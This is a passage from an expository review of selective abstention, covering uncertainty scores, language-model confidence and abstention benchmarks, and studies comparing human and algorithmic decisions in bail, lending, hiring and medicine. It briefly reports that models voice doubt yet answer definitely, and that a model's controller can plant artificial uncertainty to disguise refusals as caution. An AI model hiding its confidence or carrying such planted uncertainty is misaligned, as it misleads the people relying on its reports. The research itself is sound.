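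Both scores pick out cases close to the model's decision boundary, where similar people in the training data had different outcomes. This uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, or looks aleatoric given the fields the model has. Both scores can miss a patient unlike anyone in the training data, who may be far from the boundary and get a probability near 1. Ruggieri and Pugnana therefore distinguish "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection", in which the model abstains when a case is too far from the training data.

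A designer can detect epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble (several copies of a model from different random starts) and checking how much their predictions differ. Suppose five copies give one applicant probabilities of 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, and another 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Both applicants average 0.58. The copies all put the first applicant close to 50%, but they have learned different things about people like the second. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one, so Rabanser compares versions saved at different points in a single training run. With either method, models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

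Conformal prediction replaces the single prediction with a set of outcomes. In its simplest form, the designer looks up the probability the model gave the true outcome in each held-out case, and finds the threshold that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new case, the set includes every outcome whose probability meets or exceeds that threshold. If new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the true outcome, however poor the model is. A bank could have its model abstain whenever the set contains both repayment and default.

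The 90% is for all applicants together, and the model is right less often on the predictions the bank would keep. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so if 40% of applicants get one, the 10% of sets that are wrong all fall among the other 60%. The model is then wrong on one in six of the predictions the bank keeps. With two outcomes, the method produces a band centred on 0.5, as entropy does. It gives the bank another way to choose the width of the band, but it ranks applicants by uncertainty in the same order.

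Language models need other scores because they write free text and because commercial providers often restrict access to the underlying probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). One option is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This can reflect any kind of uncertainty, but it can also reflect the wording of the request. Another is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a related score, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Scores based on repetition detect answers that vary between attempts, but they miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

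*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares these scores on four models. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.85 for stated confidence and 0.73 to 0.81 for agreement across ten samples. Stated confidence ranked answers better for three of the four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, where its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for agreement. It also takes much less compute, since it needs one answer instead of ten. However, its AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.75 in two other comparisons in the paper, so a good result on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

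### Confident mistakes

In the example of 1,000 cases, staff never see the 40 cases that the model gets wrong with confidence. Under the advice design, they see those cases along with the model's confident but wrong predictions.

A model can make most of its mistakes with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions where the evidence was hard to find. The model stated a confidence of at least 90% on 118 answers, averaging 98%, and 22 of those were wrong. It stated a lower confidence on only five answers, four of which were wrong, so sending answers below 90% to human reviewers would have caught only 4 of the 26 mistakes. A higher threshold might catch more, but it is hard to separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all of them have a confidence close to 100%.

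A change in the population since training can also produce confident mistakes. Suppose a large local employer closes after the bank has trained its model. Applicants with the same steady work records still get a score of 0.85, although perhaps 65% of them will now repay. The model doesn't abstain, and officers continue to see "low risk". The bank will eventually notice the defaults among applicants it approved. If the economy improves instead, people the model confidently rejects would now repay, but the bank won't find out because it only has repayment records for applicants it approved (selective labels).

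Doku used 100,000 film ratings to test the effect of time. A model predicted how viewers would rate films, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it had already seen. The confidence score worked well for new viewers. The typical error (root mean square error, in stars) fell steadily from 1.057 with no abstention to 1.012 when the model abstained on the least certain quarter of predictions. When the model learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention but rose to 1.035 at 25%, worse than with no abstention. Doku's explanation is that predictions for viewers with long histories looked safe even when their tastes had changed.

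Updating the threshold didn't help, because a count of old ratings contains no information about whose tastes have changed. Doku re-estimated the threshold on each block of 5,000 ratings before predicting the next block, and the average error at 15% abstention was 1.032, compared with 1.028 for the original threshold. Other scores did better. Disagreement among five models reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention, and a score based on how recent the ratings were kept it near 1.017. Neither gave a completely steady improvement.

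From these results, Doku argues that abstention works when a model is uncertain because it lacks data and becomes unreliable when the world has changed. The argument is plausible, but the evidence about a changed world comes from a single dataset, as Doku acknowledges, with differences of a few hundredths of a star. The evidence about missing data is also weaker than it looks. In the hospital data, measures of the amount of data available to the model accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in its confidence. Doku attributes the hospital model's uncertainty to missing data mainly because the curve is steady, but the steady curve is what the argument is meant to explain.

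Doku also counts three online shopping datasets as successes, but in at least one of them the score is the predicted chance of a purchase. Only 1.73% of the lowest-scoring visitors bought something, so predicting "no purchase" for all of them would have been right 98% of the time. This result shows that the model can predict purchases, but not that the score can find the model's mistakes.

A low confidence score doesn't always mean a likely mistake, either. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can make it artificially uncertain about chosen inputs while its overall accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to refuse service to people and present the refusal as caution.

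### How well language models abstain

Most abstention tests for language models use questions that have no good answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain.

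The systems in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old, but some of the same patterns appear in newer ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models images with instructions for a robot. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention, and model size made little difference. Across six models from several companies, models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there and 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object.

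In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question included an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

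Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as an error when the right answer is among the options. But a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell whether it is listed, and under selective abstention it should abstain either way. Astra abstained most often and was the most accurate on the questions it answered, which is what a useful uncertainty score would produce. Abstention rates still varied so much between models that, in an organisation that relies on a model's own abstentions, replacing one model with another could change the share of cases staff receive from almost none to more than half.

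Tests of stated confidence on ordinary questions come closer to what selective abstention needs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private questions and calculated each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and result (lower is better). Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated, but its score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than random guessing are a stronger reason to test a model's confidence separately from its accuracy.

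The clinical audits provide the most direct evidence, because Chatrath and colleagues used stated confidence to decide which audits a person should review. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.71 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12). Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal accuracy, 72.5% and 72.8%. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's audits and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts better. Some systems offered few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target with the required margin sent every audit to a person.

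All 16 systems were more accurate on the half of the audits where they were most confident. Sonnet 5 got 83.7% of that half right, which implies about 61% on the other half. Organisations can therefore reasonably expect a current model to be wrong more often on cases where it is uncertain, provided they check this on their own recent cases.

The error rate on the less confident half was 39%, but sending those audits to clinicians reduces errors only if clinicians would get fewer than 39% of them wrong. Chatrath and colleagues had no measurements of clinicians' accuracy on these audits, so they assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, while noting that the audits a system passes on may be harder than average. One system, GPT-5.6 Luna, would miss the target if reviewers were right less than 89% of the time.

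## Do people do better on the uncertain cases?

The second premise behind selective abstention is that people make fewer errors than the model on the cases it is uncertain about. Testing this directly means comparing the error rates of the model and of unaided people on the same cases, with known outcomes, grouped by the model's uncertainty. The best-known comparisons of people and models don't group their results this way, but some group cases by risk or complexity, which gives indirect evidence.

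### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published the founding work on the question. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) call it a puzzle that most high-stakes predictions still rely on human judgement even though very simple formulas often predict better than experts. The work they cite in favour of formulas includes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Grove and colleagues (2000).

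A formula that does better than people on average could still do worse on particular cases. The standard example is the "broken leg" case. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. A friend correctly predicts that he won't, because she knows that he broke his leg this morning and the formula doesn't include that fact.

This example supports human judgement but not an uncertainty threshold. The formula's prediction has high confidence, so nobody would ask the friend.

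However, weaker facts can change a decision when the model is uncertain. Suppose a loan officer learns a fact about the woman with a 0.58 probability of repaying. The fact would lower her chances to even odds if it were about 1.4 times as common among defaulters as among those who repay. For the applicant at 0.85, it would have to be 5.7 times as common. The premise is therefore plausible where people have information the model lacks and weigh it correctly.

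### Two studies of bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges with a model that predicted what defendants would do if released. Outcomes were available only for defendants whom judges had released, so the researchers relied partly on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. The behavior of people whom only a lenient judge releases therefore gives some idea of how those jailed by a strict judge would have behaved.

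In one simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures cover the whole caseload. If most of the gain came from defendants whose risk was clear from the record, judges could still match or outperform the model on the cases it found uncertain.

A judge who departs from a model's prediction isn't necessarily mistaken, since she may have information the model lacks or different priorities. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a statistical test for systematic mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post, the paper found that a substantial portion of judges in New York City's pretrial system make such mistakes.

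Lack of feedback may be one reason. In an experiment described in Yale Scientific, Lin and other researchers asked people to predict reoffending without telling them whether they were right. An algorithm did substantially better, especially on violent crime, where participants consistently overestimated the risk. When participants got feedback, they adjusted their predictions to the lower rate of reoffending. Judges may wait two years to learn an outcome, if they learn it at all, so experiments with immediate feedback may overstate how well people predict at work.

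A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a result more favourable to judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, the judge could set cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

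Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Earlier studies compared courts before and after reforms that included the same tool, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe those studies' findings as conflicting.

Comparing the unaided judge with the tool alone is more relevant to the automation design. The tool didn't decide any cases alone, so the researchers calculated the range of results it could have had. When the tool recommended bail but the judge released the person, they could see whether the person committed a new crime. When the tool recommended release but the judge set bail, they couldn't know whether the person would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, so they allowed for both possibilities.

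Even with this allowance, the tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge. Bail counts as unnecessary here if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. The two generally didn't differ significantly in how often they released someone who went on to commit a crime. Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge when given the same information as the tool.

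Whether the judge was better overall depends on how much weight each error is given. The results favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as releasing someone who commits a new crime. If the two errors are weighted equally, the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the results favoured the tool.

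### Why the bail studies differ

The two studies tested different algorithms in different courts. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model for the task, while the Wisconsin tool applies fixed rules to a short list of facts. A tool that would improve on the average judge in a large city may not improve on the judge in one county.

The studies also measured success differently. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed in one simulation and the crime rate fixed in the other. The Wisconsin tool had its own thresholds and tended to be harsher than the judge when the two differed. A harsh threshold produces many unnecessary bail decisions even if the tool ranks people well.

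Suppose 25 of 100 arrestees would commit a new crime. The judge sets bail for 30 people, including 12 of the 25, and makes 31 errors, of which 18 are unnecessary bail decisions and 13 are missed crimes. The tool sets bail for 50 people, including 20 of the 25, and makes 35 errors. If the tool set bail for only the 30 people it ranked as riskiest, and 15 of them would have committed a crime, it would make 25 errors. The tool therefore makes more errors than the judge at its own threshold, but fewer when it sets bail for the same number of people as the judge.

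The choice of outcome also matters, because the tool's recommendation partly reflects the risk of missing court, but the main analysis tests it only against new crimes. If the tool recommends bail for someone who would have missed court but committed no crime, the analysis counts that as an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the tool was also harsher than the judge when they used other outcomes.

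Neither study reports error rates by model uncertainty. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues examined combinations of risk scores and concluded that the judge should follow the tool only when the scores for missing court and for new crime are both relatively high and the tool also flags a risk of violence. Under worst-case assumptions, following this rule would reduce the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

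This rule resembles selective abstention because it leaves most cases to the judge, but a high risk score can still be an uncertain prediction. The overall rate of new crime was 25%, so people with the highest scores may have had close to an even chance of committing one. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the chance is even, and only 0.47 bits when the risk is 10%. An entropy threshold might therefore withhold the recommendation in the cases where the trial supports following it.

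### Human and automated underwriting

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in car lending, which is closer to the bank example. The experiment randomly assigned applications (140,000, according to the working paper) to human or automated underwriting. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

People and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human performance fell considerably while the algorithm's stayed relatively stable. If those are also the loans the algorithm is uncertain about, selective abstention would send people the cases where they do worse than the algorithm.

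Jansen and colleagues don't group loans by the model's uncertainty, but risk is a reasonable substitute in lending. Most borrowers repay, so a higher risk of default usually means a probability closer to 0.5. A borrower with a 5% risk of default has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and one with a 30% risk has 0.88 bits. As a bank lowered its entropy threshold for referral, it would refer the riskier borrower first. Complexity is a weaker substitute, because a model can be confident about a loan that a person finds complicated.

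Some of the gap between people and the algorithm may come from incentives. It was larger at underwriting thresholds where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, summarises this as people doing worse where they had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. Better supervision could reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help if the cause is people's limited ability to analyse complex loans. Jansen and colleagues consider their results consistent with both explanations.

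The lender's guidelines on how to price risk factors such as credit score and income, which Jansen and colleagues describe in a supplement, may also have limited what the underwriters could contribute. A loan officer who can call an applicant's employer and act on the answer might do better. Still, the experiment is the clearest reason not to assume that loan officers do well on applications that are difficult for a model to assess.

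### Finding what people can add

A person can make more errors than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) therefore examines whether experts add value that no algorithmic forecasting rule could capture, and questions whether comparing accuracy is enough to show this.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, the same researchers look for this value in three steps:

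1. Group together cases that the algorithm can't tell apart, such as patients with the same risk score.
2. Within each group, compare the experts' decisions with the outcomes.
3. If the two are correlated, the experts are using something that the algorithm has missed.

The researchers applied this method to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared physicians' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score with nine inputs. Patients counted as needing admission if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

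| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

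Physicians were less accurate than most of these rules because they admitted nearly everyone who might need care. They were slightly more accurate than the similarly cautious rule of admitting patients with a score above 0.

Physicians' decisions also remained correlated with outcomes among patients with the same risk score, at most values of the score. This held just above and below the recommended threshold for admission, where a hospital would have most reason to want a second opinion. Alur and colleagues point out that a physician can examine the patient directly. The correlation is the best evidence here that people have useful information on close calls, although the study grouped patients by risk score rather than by a measure of uncertainty.

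A physician can have useful information that a model's score lacks and still make more errors. Suppose 100 patients have the same score and 30 of them need admission. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a rule based on the score should send everyone home, which makes 30 errors. A physician admits 80 patients, including all 30 who need it, and makes 50 errors. None of the 20 patients she sends home needed admission, so she can tell some patients apart when the score can't, but deferring to her raises the number of errors from 30 to 50.

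The result reverses if failing to admit a patient who needs care is four times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The hospital should then admit anyone with a risk above 20%. The score gives all 100 patients a 30% risk, so a hospital following it would admit them all, 70 of them unnecessarily. The physician makes only 50 unnecessary admissions and doesn't miss anyone who needs care.

A hospital can also use the physician's decision to improve the prediction. In this example, patients she sends home have no risk and those she admits have a risk of 37.5%. Replacing a 30% prediction for everyone with these two figures lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.1875. Alur and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the expert's prediction, and take a group in which no algorithm of a chosen type has a covariance with the outcome of more than $\alpha$ in size.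 A simple regression on the expert's prediction then has a lower squared error than any of those algorithms by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$$

This result supports combining the two sources, which isn't the same as letting the person decide alone.

It is also hard to identify the patients for whom a physician's opinion adds information. When the researchers grouped 2,893 of the patients by all nine inputs to the score, they got 669 groups, most with only a few people. They could show that physicians added information on average, but testing hundreds of tiny groups separately would produce many chance findings.

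### When people help with confident predictions

The cases where a model is uncertain may not be the ones where people can help. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, on 500 chest X-rays. It treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer.

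For 148 patients, or 29.6% of the sample, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse. On these X-rays, the radiologists' answers correlated more strongly with the correct answers than any algorithm's did. Because the algorithms agreed, an uncertainty score based on disagreement between their answers would not have deferred any of these patients. A score based on their probabilities might have deferred some, because eight algorithms can give the same answer without being confident.

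The radiologists' advantage mostly disappears in the error counts. Based on the published rates, 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 didn't. The algorithms predicted a collapse for every patient, so each made 42 errors. The radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. The first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms on 35 patients and was right about 18 of them, so using his answers instead would have prevented one error. His answers were still informative, since about 49% of the patients he thought were clear had a collapse, compared with 79% of the others.

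The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information that the model lacked. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists could add, since a doctor who also sees the patient may know more.

In one task in the same paper, people predicted from photographs whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. A predictor based on 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants, but people's answers contained information that the predictor lacked. All its predictions on the test photographs were close to 0 or 1, so an entropy threshold would have sent none of them to people, even though more than a quarter were wrong.

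### Cases that are hard for both

The same cases are often hard for people and models because both rely on much of the same evidence. A blurred X-ray is hard for both a radiologist and an algorithm to classify. A loan applicant with two missed payments and a new job resembles some past borrowers who repaid and others who defaulted, so the outcome is hard to predict for both a loan officer reading the file and a model.

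Nalisnick and colleagues use a model of human judgement that shows how this can affect error rates. They treat a person's answer as a random draw from his beliefs. If he thinks an applicant has a 65% chance of repaying, he predicts repayment 65% of the time. If his beliefs match the true probability $p$, his chance of being right is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model is confident about 800 and uncertain about 200. The more likely outcome has a probability of 0.95 in each confident case and 0.65 in each uncertain one. Staff have the same information as the model and answer in this way.

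| Cases | Model's error rate | Staff's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 confident cases | 5% | 9.5% |
| 200 uncertain cases | 35% | 45.5% |
| All 1,000 cases | 11% | 16.7% |

Staff would make 91 errors on the uncertain cases, compared with the model's 70. A manager who knows only that staff err on 16.7% of cases overall would expect them to make about 33.

Real staff may be more consistent than this. If they always chose the more likely outcome, they would match the model's 35% error rate on the uncertain cases, still much higher than the 11% they would average over all cases. Cases that are hard for the model are less likely to be hard for a person who has different evidence, as the physicians in the triage study did.

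### Why human judgement appeals in uncertain domains

People may prefer human judgement under uncertainty even when it performs worse. In nine studies with a total of 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict (*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*).

Their explanation is that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 5 units feels larger than the difference between being off by 20 and by 25. Participants favored methods that seemed more likely to give a nearly perfect answer and, all else being equal, preferred methods with more variable performance.

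Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 units, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 the other half. The person's average error is 12.5, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if people's displeasure equals the square root of the error, it averages 3.2 with the algorithm and 2.5 with the person, so they will choose the person.

This preference can be reasonable when only a nearly perfect answer is useful. In lending or bail, though, a wrong decision is no less harmful because the decision-maker had a good chance of being exactly right. An officer's judgement may seem more valuable than it is because "she will repay" can turn out to be exactly right, while a prediction of 0.58 never can.

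Dietvorst and Bharti compared more and less predictable domains. They didn't study individual cases where a model's prediction was too uncertain to use. Their findings help explain why handing uncertain decisions to people seems sensible, but give no reason to think that people will make fewer errors.

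## What human overrides of algorithms show

Courts, employers and public agencies usually let people override an algorithm, and the results of those overrides may provide evidence that people have knowledge that a model lacks. Each override is a specific disagreement with the model, so it tests human judgement more directly than a comparison of averages does. Unlike in a deferred decision, however, the person chooses the case and has already seen the prediction.

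### Bail judges and their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrest, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release. Sargeant and colleagues cite this study as evidence about lenders, but it contains no lending decisions.

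A judge may detain more people than the algorithm recommends because they are stricter, not because they misjudge risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 miss court or are rearrested, a misconduct rate of 15%. If the algorithm released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores and 10 of them missed court or were rearrested, its rate would be 12.5%. The gap of 2.5 percentage points measures how much worse the judge is at ranking defendants by risk.

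The algorithm's 80 people include some whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing (selective labels). Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of judges, in this court among defendants arrested at the same time and place:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score. Random assignment means that every judge sees a similar mix of them.
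2. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released.
3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how the whole group would behave if every member went free.
4. Repeat this for other scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

Some judges release almost everyone with a low score, so the line often needs little extending. The extended line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm would release. Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

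Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the standard error of 14 points means that the true share could be as low as about 40%. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the 90% and 10% figures and reports that most overrides were no better than random.

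The judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to detain, because the people they detained were, on average, safer than the people they released. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested. Total incidents would still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

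The result holds up well under other assumptions. It changes little when the outcome is only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse. At least 87% still do worse when the researchers extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assume the best case for judges beyond that point. The share rises to 95% against a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

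However, these judges had little chance to learn anything for themselves. They generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, the defence lawyer or the prosecutor, then announced the decision by video in a hearing that usually took less than five minutes. A judge who questions people in court may have more to add.

### What separates the better judges

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers split them into two groups. They classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and classed the rest as high-skill. Some high-skill judges may therefore have done worse than the algorithm too. Overall, though, the misconduct rate for the high-skill group was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the low-skill group was 3.5 points above it.

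The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. If judges had followed these predicted decisions, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used private information, some of which was in the report.

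Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put less weight on demographic facts such as race and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

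Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' advantage. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the advantage comes from changing what defendants did. That part is still useful to a court, but it isn't evidence that these judges could tell which defendants were dangerous.

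Judges' skill was fairly stable over time, with a correlation of 0.64 between their performance in the first and second halves of the caseload after allowing for statistical noise. But a court would find it hard to identify skilled judges in advance. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict performance. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most estimates of individual skill were too imprecise to classify a judge reliably.

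Under selective abstention, a deferred case goes to whoever is on duty. The formula for deferral uses an average unaided error rate, which can combine a few people who would improve on the model with many who wouldn't. Sending the same cases only to people with a good record could reduce errors where a general policy raises them, but the organisation would first need several hundred outcomes for each person.

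### Hiring managers and doctors

A study of hiring found a similar result with a different method. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined the introduction of a job test at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups. The firms encouraged managers to use the results but left the decision to them, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations before and after. Testing increased new employees' average time in the job by about 15%.

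Managers made an exception when, for example, they hired someone from the middle group while passing over someone from the high group. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. If exceptions mostly reflected good private information, these managers should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes.

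The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that a typical exception was a bad hire. A manager who makes few exceptions may make good ones. In the bail study, by contrast, judges' override rates were not significantly related to their performance, so a low override rate isn't a reliable sign of skill. Length of employment is also a narrow measure. A manager might knowingly hire a better worker who is likely to leave sooner, which would count as a worse hire in the study.

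Doctors depart from guidelines in much the same way. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck and co-authors, 2021) examined treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A doctor has good reason to depart from a guideline if a patient will benefit unusually much or little from treatment. Angelova and colleagues report that measurable differences of this kind didn't justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Doctors might still respond to something that no record measures. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study by Finkelstein and co-authors, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. Neither study involves a model with a confidence score, so neither separates clear cases from close calls.

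### When the score itself was wrong

The most favourable evidence for overrides comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If a child's score for risk of removal from the home is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

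The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores as though parts of a family's history didn't exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to examine whether workers followed wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

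In a longer paper under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after. They compared reports that should have had the same score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. When the tool showed a score that was too low, the odds that a worker would order an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it showed the correct score. The odds that these investigations would find that the family needed services or that an earlier case should be reopened were also higher, by a factor of about 2.8, so the workers were responding to real signs of need.

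Workers may have been less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly marked a report for mandatory investigation, workers ordered more investigations, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The tool made this error in only 41 reports, too few to be sure. Fogliato and colleagues also describe Bushway and co-authors' study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong recommendations. Judges became more lenient when a recommended sentence for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. People don't always notice wrong recommendations, and whether they do may depend on the direction of the error.

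The child-welfare results are also limited because the fault didn't affect families at random. Those with wrong scores may have differed from other families in ways that workers could see. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that the county doesn't assign calls to workers at random either, since different shifts receive different kinds of call. This rules out the method used to compare bail judges with their algorithm.

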